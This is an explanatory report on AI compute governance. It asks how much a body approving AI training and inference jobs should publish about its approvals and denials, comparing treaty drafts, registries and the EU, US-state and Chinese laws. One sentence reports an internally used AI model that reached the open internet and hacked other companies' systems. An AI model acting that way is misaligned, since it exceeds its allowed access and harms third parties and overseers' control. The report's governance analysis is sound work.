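# Publishing or Withholding Decisions to Approve and Deny AI Training and Inference Jobs

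## What decisions would a body approving AI workloads make, and what record would they leave?

Workload approval is a proposed way of limiting artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who wants to run a large computing job on AI chips would first need permission from a public authority, either national or international. Someone would have to decide how much to publish about the authority's approvals and denials. Outsiders need some information about these decisions to notice favoritism, which means treating similar applications differently because of who the applicants are. But the records also contain companies' trade secrets, military plans and sometimes information that would help a person build a weapon.

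### Chips, jobs and FLOP

AI chips are processors specialised for the large amounts of multiplication that AI systems need. A common one, NVIDIA's H100, performs about 10^15 (a million billion) arithmetic operations a second. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training creates or changes an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing its parameters. Any training or inference job is a workload, and a job that trains a model is a training run.

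FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic steps in a job, regardless of how fast they run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s finishes the smaller job in under two minutes and the larger in under three hours.

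One reason to require approval before training is that people often learn what a model can do only once it exists, sometimes only after its release, and by then someone may have stolen it (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Before training, the developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, so a regulator can use that figure as a stand-in for risk. Belfield expects governments to begin by requiring notice of large runs, then to require a risk assessment, and in time perhaps to require advance approval, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

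FLOP is a rough proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting FLOP because no one can predict a model's capabilities before training. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year, so any fixed limit would allow more capable models over time.

No body that approves AI workloads exists today, as far as the public record shows. The closest equivalent is the US government's control over access to finished models, which already raises the problem of what to publish. In June 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that a sudden export ban had made Anthropic switch off new models. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the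 administration had begun choosing which companies and other bodies could use the newest systems, although a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had not released the framework behind it, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

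In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). None of these steps involves approving AI workloads. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China is open to oversight within the United Nations.

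The remaining sources are draft proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware and found that four include approval before training. The one by Scher and colleagues sets out the procedure article by article, so it is the best source on what decisions such a body would make.

### The approval procedure in the MIRI draft

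Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft, published in November 2025, describes a coalition of states headed by an Executive Council. The Council's first two members are the United States and China, and each member has a veto. The Council appoints a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, a specialist staff below the Council.

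Three rules sort training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without telling anyone. Above 10^24 FLOP they may not train at all, a ban that would catch DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3×10^24. Between those figures, a run needs approval. (Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP.)

The state in whose jurisdiction a company operates, rather than the company itself, must report a planned training run to the Technical Body before the run begins. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Technical Body staff read this material under supervision, either at the data centre or through a secure link, with safeguards against copying and a log of who looked at what. They can ask for more documents, and they can deny the run solely because they did not get enough access to the data.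 They also agree in advance on small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer reports each one it makes.

Next, two on-site inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, must approve the training in writing before it can start. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. Their stated task is to confirm that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. The whitelist matters because better methods can make a model more capable without any increase in FLOP. It can cover every part of the work, from the model's structure to how the developer selects data. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

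After approving a training run, the Technical Body can monitor it and call for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) as well as the final version. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it judges that training can safely continue. It may also test the finished model. If a state discovers a large run that somebody started without permission, the state must halt and report it, and the run can resume only with the Technical Body's approval.

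The director-general can also grant exemptions, which the draft calls carveouts, for activities he or she considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exemption may let a run exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval. Either Council member can veto an exemption.

The procedure covers access in detail but includes little about the decision itself. Scher and colleagues set no deadline for an answer, list no grounds for refusal beyond the whitelist and the access rule, and do not require inspectors to explain a refusal. A company that is refused cannot appeal. Its government can raise a concern about how the agreement is working and, if that isn't settled, take it to the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the two states whose inspectors made the decision. Scher and colleagues present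 the text as an illustration whose details negotiators would fill in, and these gaps don't show that inspectors would be unfair. But favoritism means departing from stated criteria, so it would be hard to identify when few criteria are stated.

Inference differs in that nobody approves it job by job. Operators must house any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility and accept continuous checks on how they use it. They declare their workloads, and the Technical Body can rerun a sample to check the declarations. This resembles what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. If the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance about a set of chips,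 the operator must turn them off.

Scher and colleagues justify the lighter rule on the grounds that, in August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem to bring superintelligence much closer. They accept that inference would also need controls if a model could use it to cause catastrophe or could automate much of AI research. Models have advanced a good deal since then, so a body set up now might well have to rule on inference jobs.

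The Technical Body may also check military and intelligence sites with more automated equipment and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues include this concession to make the agreement easier to accept, but they admit that unequal checks could damage the agreement if states come to see them as unfair.

### Where the information goes

The Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, so that each can check compliance for itself. Under the text, it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Other member states get much less. The Council may invite some of them to its deliberations and show them sensitive material for that purpose, and the Technical Body may tell their officials which tests it ran on a model and summarise the results.

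The draft also obliges staff to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. Combined with the duty to share, this protects an applicant's secrets from everyone except the US and Chinese governments. A French or Indian company would have reason to worry, since its strongest competitors are likely to be American or Chinese. The wording may offer some protection, because code that staff read on site and never copy is arguably not something the Technical Body has "received", but Scher and colleagues do not settle the point.

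None of the fifteen articles requires approvals or denials to be published, though two come close. Under Article XII, a state that takes forcible action against a dangerous project, such as sabotage or an airstrike, must issue a public statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body *may* share detailed information with the public if the director-general thinks this necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A complaint about unequal treatment is unlikely to meet that test. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, publishes regular detailed reports despite its own confidentiality rule, so they evidently think a body can protect secrets and still report publicly. Elsewhere they list "transparency measures" among the safeguards against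 governments abusing their new powers, but they do not write one for approval decisions.

### The decision record

Whatever the body publishes, it will hold a file on each application, from the request to the reasons for the outcome. That file is the decision record. A register is a list of such records, or of selected fields from them, that is open to a stated audience. The draft defines neither, but its procedure implies most of the contents. Leaving aside the code and data themselves, about ten fields would describe a case:

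- the applicant
- the sponsoring state that reported the run
- the dates of filing, decision and computation
- the FLOP, both estimated and actual
- the facility
- the purpose
- the type of data
- the outcome
- the reasons
- the reviewers

The record needs dates to show which rules applied to each decision. The director-general can change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and the change holds for thirty days before it needs the Council's approval. Two identical applications filed two weeks apart could therefore properly be judged under different rules, and a reader without the dates would mistake the difference for bias.

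The outcome field needs more than two values. A run may be *approved*, when both inspectors consent, or *approved with conditions*, when one of them asks for modifications. It may be *denied*. It may also be *withdrawn*. The draft does not mention withdrawal, but any applicant who hears informally that a refusal is coming will consider it, since it leaves no denial on file. While a run is *pending*, with no deadline, the body can refuse it by never answering. A run already under way may be *paused*. A job may also be *exempted*, and if the director-general exempts a whole class of work, there may be no individual decision to record.

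The compute threshold for requiring approval determines, before any decision about publication, whether the register is a handful of recognisable cases or a large set of statistics. Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt runs at the frontier of scale, around 10^26 FLOP, once or twice a year each. A register of those runs would fit on a page, and readers could probably guess the companies' names even if the body removed them. The MIRI threshold is ten thousand times lower. A thousand H100s reach it in under three hours, so a single mid-sized data centre could in principle generate several applications a day. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison start licensing at 10^25 FLOP, which would produce a far shorter list than MIRI's threshold.

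Three invented applications will serve as test cases in what follows. Every detail in the table is made up.

| Field | Application A | Application B | Application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | AI company | University institute | Defence ministry |
| Sponsoring state | On the Executive Council | Not on the Council | On the Executive Council |
| Filing to decision | 20 days | 75 days | 2 days |
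| Size | 5×10^23 FLOP | 4×10^22 FLOP | 2,000 H100s, running continuously |
| Facility | Commercial data centre | National computing centre | Military data centre |
| Purpose | Train a general language model | Train a model of biological sequences | Run a finished model for defence work |
| Data type | Text and computer code | Genetic and protein sequences | Classified inputs |
| Outcome | Approved | Denied | Exempted |
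| Reasons | Within the limit; all techniques on the whitelist | Could help someone design a pathogen | National security |
| Reviewers | Technical staff; both inspectors consented | Technical staff; one inspector withheld consent | Director-general; no Council veto |

Application A is the ordinary case. A thousand H100s would finish it in about six days, and it sits at half the permitted maximum.

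B is harder. An inspector may refuse it even though it looks safer than A. It is less than a tenth of A's size, and the draft encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery. The reason for refusing B is also sensitive to publish.

C goes further than the MIRI text, which offers sensitive sites lighter checks but never fully exempts their inference. It represents the request a defence ministry would probably make to a body that did approve inference jobs. The training limits also fit such work badly, because at the chips' rated speed C would pass 10^24 operations in about six days and keep running, without having trained anything.

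The rows on sponsoring state, timing and outcome show quick, favourable answers for Council members and a slow refusal for the non-member, which could suggest favouritism. The rows on data and reasons contain an innocent explanation. What a reader concludes depends on which rows they can see.

Four audiences might see the records. The applicant already knows nearly everything in its own file except the reasons and the reviewers' deliberations, but it knows nothing about anyone else's. Other governments want to know whether their companies get the same treatment as American and Chinese ones, and some also have intelligence services that would mine the facility and purpose fields. A closed auditor is an independent reader who sees the full records and publishes only conclusions. The MIRI draft does not provide for one. Under it, the two powers separately check for violations of the agreement,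 and neither has much reason to look for bias in its own favour. The fourth audience is the public, which includes journalists, researchers, A's competitors and anyone who wonders why B was denied. A public register cannot be open to only some of these people. This problem does not arise under the current draft, because the public would have no right to learn that A, B or C had been filed unless the director-general saw a risk of extinction in withholding that information.

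## What do existing proposals and laws make public?

The MIRI draft would let two governments see almost everything and the public almost nothing. Other proposals range from publishing nearly all AI research as it happens to keeping every disclosure inside a government office. The laws that the European Union, China, California and New York have adopted fall between these extremes. Few of these proposals and laws were designed around permission for a computing job. They deal mostly with models, companies or research, so they cover some rows of a decision record more fully than others.

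### Publishing the research itself

The most open proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues. In Plan A, the course they recommend, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and humanity delays it until 2040. The deal also makes AI research public, and a supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, explains how.

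The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run only models on an approved list. Research data centres carry out training and experiments, and their operators must log everything that happens there. The logs go into three databases:

- An opaque internal database holds the model's weights (its parameters), its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while running), some datasets and some training settings. No person may look at these directly.
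- A transparent internal database holds the rest, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems.
- A public database records whatever enters or leaves the building, including researchers' work on the machines.

Anyone can request an item from the transparent internal database, and once an item leaves the building, everyone can read it. Members of the public can also buy computing time inside the building to run experiments on partially trained models.

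Weights are the main exception because a stolen copy would help secret projects catch up and make misuse easier. To stop anyone from smuggling weights out, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. At that speed, a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each (roughly a terabyte) would take more than eleven days to send, even using the whole channel.

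Much less information about inference would be made public. AI systems that do AI research would run inside the research data centres. Operators would have to log other high-risk uses, such as robot building and research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry those logs to the research centres for safety researchers to study. Most ordinary use could go unrecorded, though only models behind the frontier would get full privacy.

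The AI Futures Project wants so much published mainly because it expects this to improve regulation. Regulators will have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which algorithms to ban. If the evidence is secret, the only well-informed experts they can consult work for the companies they regulate. Showing the evidence to rival companies helps, since they have a motive to expose one another's recklessness, but they also share an interest in light regulation. If the evidence is shown to selected academics, the government chooses them. Publishing it avoids both problems and also helps outside evaluators, who today often have to justify each request to a company in advance and so can miss whatever they did not think to ask about.

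The project also argues that open research would help expose favoritism. When a company complains of persecution, the public and the courts have trouble telling whether the regulator is punishing a company it dislikes or merely enforcing the rules. If the research is open, outsiders can compare what the company did with how the regulator treated it.

That comparison requires records of both the research and how the regulator treated it, but the supplement describes only records of the research. If a regulator refuses a training run, there is nothing to log. Readers could therefore follow Application A, the approved language model, from the first line of code, but might never hear of Application B, the university's biology model, unless the university complained. Plan A makes public most of the evidence behind a decision but does not commit the regulator to publishing its own file.

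*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises a related objection. It welcomes broad public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that Plan A makes all computing visible without settling how governments would decide which uses to permit. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work, and experts everywhere debate it in public. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to one. The general rule becomes that a practice is banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic argues that international agreements exist to narrow such contests, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do.

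Like the MIRI draft, Plan A states few criteria for decisions. Publishing the research would not make up for the missing criteria when outsiders check decisions for favoritism. One of the plan's authors answered that they had debated how much structure to add and would gladly accept a better design, but still consider openness without fixed procedures a large improvement on the present.

The same critic worries that the monitoring equipment in Plan A would make it easy for governments to read most of what people ask AI systems. The critic says the full guarantee that nobody keeps the data would cover computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while the equivalent of a hundred billion would have no guarantee. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. An approving body that ruled on inference jobs would face a similar problem, because its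 files could describe customers as well as developers.

Other readers of *AI 2040* objected to publishing the research at all. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, pointed out that new techniques might make already downloaded models dangerously capable. Another reader feared that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that limits on large computing clusters would no longer work.

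The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would reach outsiders under full openness. The estimate is 47% under "filtered transparency", where researchers and auditors work inside a secure perimeter and release redacted reports that both governments approve. It falls to 14% if nobody inside could leave or communicate. The project admits that it has no security expertise, and these figures shouldn't be relied on heavily, but they explain why it chose full public scrutiny. If filtering already leaks nearly half of the progress, full scrutiny adds only another twenty percentage points. Someone who expected filtering to leak a tenth would probably choose filtering.

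The project also concedes that openness could discourage companies from doing safety research that might embarrass them, and that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably resist it. In the comments under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* (2026), one of its authors wrote that full transparency is not a "load bearing" part of the plan. According to another comment, most training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it in full. The fallback, filtered transparency, is closer to what an approving body might do. Auditors would write up what happened, and governments would decide which parts outsiders may read.

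### Dividing the information item by item

Plan A makes information public by default, with exceptions, while Belfield (2025) considers each item separately in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. The paper starts from promises that sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish how they assess and manage risks, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share a fuller version with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield, who expected notice of large training runs to lead eventually to advance approval, lists eight things a company could disclose before such a run.

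| Item | Benefit of telling the public | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Schools, job centres and others can prepare | Competitors learn release plans |
| Expected FLOP | People can better predict what the model will do | Competitors learn costs and performance |
| Training data | Informs debate about copyright and likely risks | Data can be a valuable asset, or evidence in a lawsuit |
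| Expected capability and risk | Holds the company to its own forecast | Competitors learn expected performance |
| Monitoring during training | Reassures people that the company is watching for surprises | May expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computers | Shows who is responsible and the likely emissions | Reveals costs and may attract attackers |
| Security measures | Spreads good practice | Shows attackers where to look |
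| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | Lets people judge how thorough the testing is | Very little |

For about half of these, Belfield says that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another" and leaves that to others. He is more definite about security, where he says a company could tell the public whether it considers its protection good enough to meet its promises, and give the details to its government. He sees hardly any reason to hide who will test the model, because companies tend to publish that afterwards. He also doubts that a cluster's location will stay secret, because a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, and satellites can photograph gas turbines and power connections.

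Belfield also notes that several of the items can be checked against one another. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amounts of computation and data used to train it. The length of a run, its FLOP, the size of its dataset and its expected capability should therefore be consistent. If a company's figures are inconsistent, outsiders have reason to ask why, even without seeing any code. A register with a few numerical fields could allow some of the same checks.

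He thinks the paperwork would be light because a company planning an expensive frontier run already has all this information. That seems right for such a company, but less obviously so for a university whose run costs a tiny fraction as much and is still large enough to need approval under the MIRI draft.

Belfield's list covers much of what a decision record would say about the job itself, including size, dates, facility and type of data. It omits the outcome, reasons and reviewers because he is writing about what companies disclose, not about regulators' decisions. Still, public notice before training could expose denials. If the university had announced B's start date and no model ever appeared, people would suspect a refusal, or at least ask. An approving body that published applications when it received them could therefore reveal many of its denials even if it didn't publish them.

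### Who is using the chips, and for what

Belfield focuses on training. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for also disclosing how people use finished models. It examines how a small group, or even one person, might use very advanced AI to seize a country. For example, company executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to work on weapons, hacking or political strategy. Others are more likely to notice in time if they know who is using AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power.

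Forethought would ideally like all of this to be public, but accepts that national security, the risk of misuse and intellectual property will sometimes prevent it. For the most sensitive uses, such as military work and AI research, it recommends a redacted public version and a full version for several trusted groups. These include many of the AI project's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors need enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and each redaction is justified.

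Forethought's arrangement is valuable mainly for its mix of readers. Application C is for an exemption that would let a defence ministry run a model continuously. If only the government saw the record, the applicant's own side would be checking the applicant. Under Forethought's arrangement, opposition legislators would also see the record, and the public could learn that an exemption existed but not its details. However, the arrangement relies on institutions that not every country has. Forethought says that its remedies are specific to democracies, and legislators from rival parties would be no help in a one-party state such as China, which is one of the two governments with a veto in the MIRI draft.

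In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published a report on AI systems that carry out AI research. The report responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to control the pace of that work. IFP lists five kinds of information that it says companies should publish. One includes how each company divides its computing among stages of training, other research and commercial inference.

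IFP would leave most of this voluntary, including the breakdown of computing. It asks Congress to legislate on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave. On commercial secrecy, IFP argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how each company automates its research outweighs the commercial cost. It would keep some breakthroughs secret.

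Voluntary disclosure would do little to reveal favoritism, because comparing applicants requires the same facts about each of them, and a company can choose to publish only favorable figures. IFP finds that companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all.

IFP also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require developers to publish a general account of how they review risk before using a model internally. Developers would also send the Department of Commerce, in confidence, a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

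### The closed registries of 2023 and 2024

Earlier proposals gave the public less. In July 2023, governments knew about large models only what companies chose to tell them. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) suggested in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that developers of models somewhat more capable than GPT-4 should have to register them with a secure government office, describing each model's size, training methods, data and known abilities. They contrasted this with the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details in a public database. They thought some commercial details deserved protection so that companies would keep innovating, and left open the possibility of sharing other information with the public.

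Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to keep registry information confidential but also to make it illegal to use an unregistered model, so customers needed a way to find out whether a model was registered. In 2023 they expected customers to ask the developer for proof. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, worked the scheme out in more detail. It would still keep most of the information confidential, but it added a searchable public list that gave each registered model an identifier. Developers would also receive digital certificates to show to customers.

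An approving body would face the same need. If a data centre may not run a large job without permission, its operator must be able to check that the permission is real, so the applicant and the authority can't keep the approval to themselves. A certificate shown only to the operator could be enough, so enforcement alone does not require a public register.

Neither registry would have given permission. McKernon and colleagues explicitly rejected licensing requirements and wanted companies to report mostly what they already knew. Hadfield and her co-authors did want substantial penalties for false or inadequate disclosure, with removal from the register as the minimum. In the 2024 version, a customer searching for a removed model would presumably find nothing, just as they would for a model that was never registered.

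### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the closest thing to a mandatory public register of powerful models. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model should not be classified this way. Paragraph 6 of the article, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets.

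As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not published the list by early December 2026. Providers of these models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025, and the Commission says that its AI Office has been receiving information from them and holding technical discussions since then. The European Commission's enforcement announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), does not mention the list, but it does mention that the Commission had that day published the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content.

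It also disclosed little about its first enforcement step. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reported that the AI Office sent formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, put the number of recipients at more than thirty, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and noted that the Commission had not published all the names. A company outside that group can't always tell whether the AI Office questioned its competitors.

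Even a complete list would show only the models that the Commission classified as risky. It would omit any model whose provider persuaded the Commission not to classify it that way, and outsiders could not easily tell such a model from one that never met the test. This is a problem because a favour to a well-connected company would probably take the form of accepting its argument against classification.

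The list would not cover the three test applications either, because A and B are far below 10^25 FLOP and C is military work, which is outside the Act's scope. A's developer would still have to publish a summary of the model's training content if it offered the model in Europe. Huxiu points out that the Act's definitions exclude models used only for research and development before release, so it is debatable how far providers' duties apply during training, which is when an approving body would decide.

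The Act as adopted in 2024 sets up a separate database, most of which will be public, for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. Police, migration, asylum and border-control systems go into a secure section with fewer details, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This is a useful middle course between publishing a sensitive case and exempting it, because the system still has an entry that somebody other than its user can find. The European Commission announced that the EU has postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, so there is little experience to judge this approach by.

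Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections and public and national security, when they handle any information they collect. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces part of the Act, shows that the same confidentiality covers documentation from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can therefore know a great deal about a model while the public sees only a summary.

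### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish frameworks for managing serious risks. IFP notes that the frameworks must cover models used only inside the company. Neither law has officials approve training runs.

SB 53 has a well-designed rule on redactions, because readers can at least see where material is missing and the developer's stated reason for removing it. A developer may redact material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

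The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly let developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, but state officials could ask for a much fuller copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

In both states, the developer is the first to decide what to cut, and the public has no independent reader of the kind Forethought recommends to tell it whether the cuts were fair. The laws can also fail to cover important events. IFP gives the example of an OpenAI model, in internal use, that reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

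China comes closest to publishing a register of approvals. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to complete a filing, which includes a security assessment, before they can lawfully offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The filing therefore works much like a licence. The regulator has published lists of completed filings since April 2024, and counted 302 services by the end of that year. An entry typically gives the model's name, the organisation behind it, its location and the filing date.

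The Chinese lists show that a regulator can routinely name successful applicants without publishing their technical files. However, the lists cover services about to reach the public, so a company can train a model of any size without appearing on them. They also omit rejected, withdrawn and pending applications. Because they give the date of the result but not of the application, readers cannot tell from them how long each company waited.

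### Do any of them publish denials?

None of these proposals or laws provides for a public list of denied applications, but most of them don't include an approval process in which an application could be denied. Belfield, IFP and the two American state laws deal with disclosure by companies, and the registries of 2023 and 2024 were meant to record models without licensing them.

The most relevant schemes are those in which an authority can refuse an application. China publishes only the successful applications. In the EU, some high-risk systems will need a certificate from an independent assessor. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires assessors to report refusals to the authority that supervises them, but not to the public. The EU database will show when a provider has recalled a system, but this covers only systems that had reached the market, not those refused a certificate beforehand.

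The hypothesis that nobody publishes denials is therefore consistent with the evidence, which comes from one working approval system and one that has barely started. Plan A is uncertain because it would let outsiders read nearly all AI research, so a regulator's refusal might well become public, but it does not say that the regulator would have to publish it. The table shows what each scheme provides. "None" means that the scheme makes no decisions of that kind.

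| Scheme | Approvals public? | Denials public? | Reasons public? | Who sees the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, full openness | Approved research is visible | Not specified | Evidence yes, official reasons not specified | Nobody may view weights directly |
| Plan A, filtered | Perhaps, in redacted reports | Not specified | Depends on redactions | US and Chinese auditors |
| Belfield | None | None | None | Home governments |
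| Forethought | Redacted records of AI use | Not specified | Not specified | Employees, officials, legislators, auditors |
| IFP | None | None | None | US government, for the most sensitive items |
| Hadfield and colleagues | Customers can ask for proof of registration | No | No | Government |
| McKernon and colleagues | Searchable list of registered models | No | No | Government |
| MIRI draft | No | No | No | US and Chinese governments |
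| EU list of systemic-risk models | Classified models, but no list found yet | Successful objections do not appear | No | European Commission |
| EU high-risk database | Yes, apart from the secure section | No | No | Commission and national authorities |
| China's filing lists | Yes | No | No | The regulator |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | None | None; SB 53 requires grounds for redactions | The developer, and state officials in part |

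## What must outsiders see to detect favoritism?

China's internet regulator publishes the services it has accepted but not the ones it has refused. Suppose a body that approves AI workloads did the same, and its list contained 40 training runs from one group of countries, bloc X, and 10 from another, bloc Y. Readers couldn't tell from the list whether the body favors X, because they wouldn't know how many applications each bloc filed. If X filed 50 and Y filed 12, the body approved 80% of X's applications and 83% of Y's. If Y filed 40, the body approved only 25% of Y's.

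A gap between 80% and 25% would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove favoritism, because Y's applications may have been riskier or less complete than X's.

### Unequal results and unequal treatment

Anyone who alleges favoritism has to show that applicants were treated differently, that their applications were alike on the stated criteria, and that the applicants' identities explain the difference.

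Outsiders can learn little about favoritism from approval rates alone. Suppose the body approves 90% of low-risk applications and 30% of high-risk ones, whoever files them. Applicant X files 40 low-risk and 10 high-risk applications, while applicant Y files 10 low-risk and 40 high-risk. The body approves 39 of X's 50 applications (78%) and 21 of Y's 50 (42%), even though it applies the same rule to both. Equal rates can also hide favoritism. If the body approves 80% of each applicant's applications but Y's are much safer than X's, it is probably holding Y to a stricter standard.

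An applicant's identity is sometimes a fair consideration. For instance, a developer that broke the conditions of its last approval may deserve closer scrutiny. But the body has to state that criterion in advance, or outsiders can't tell the extra scrutiny from a grudge.

The definition of favoritism takes the criteria as given, so it misses bias in the criteria themselves. If a company persuaded the staff who keep the MIRI draft's whitelist to add its preferred method and leave out a rival's, inspectors could apply the list consistently and still favor that company. Because the individual decisions would look correct, outsiders would also need a dated history of the criteria and the names of those who asked for each change.

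### Who is in the denominator

An approval rate depends heavily on which applications the body counts. In each of the table's four hypothetical histories for bloc Y, ten runs go ahead.

| What happened | Runs planned | Filed | Withdrawn | Decided | Approved | Approvals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers wanted to train | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Staff hinted at refusals, and developers withdrew | 40 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
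| Developers expected refusals and never applied | 40 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Developers applied and the body refused most of them | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 25% |

A register of approvals and denials would look the same in the first three cases. Adding withdrawals would reveal the second, because 28 withdrawals from one bloc and none from the other would be hard to explain by chance. The register still wouldn't show why each developer withdrew, and some could have lost their funding or changed direction.

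Pending cases also distort the rate. For example, after the first Trump administration placed tariffs on Chinese imports in 2018, companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt particular products. USTR posted the requests and its decisions online. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, counted 13,747 requests about the first two groups of products by 17 June 2019. USTR had approved 18% of them, denied 55% and not yet decided the other 27%.

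At that point a reader could have calculated an approval rate of 18% of all requests, or 25% of decided ones. The final rate was about 35%, based on the figures for each group in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (Eldes, Lee and Osgood, 2025), so USTR must have approved roughly 60% of the requests still pending. Slow cases did far better than quick ones, so an early count would have been unfair to any group whose cases took longer. Comparing applications of the same age would fix this, for example by measuring the share of each bloc's applications that had an answer after 30 days and after 90.

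The body can also favor an applicant by deciding its case faster. A developer that has rented thousands of chips pays for them while it waits, and a rival that gets its answer two months sooner may release its model first. Outsiders therefore need the filing date and decision date of every case, and the number of days in between that the body spent waiting for documents from the applicant. In the earlier test cases, Application A took 20 days and Application B took 75, but B's university may have spent 50 of those days finding a missing dataset.

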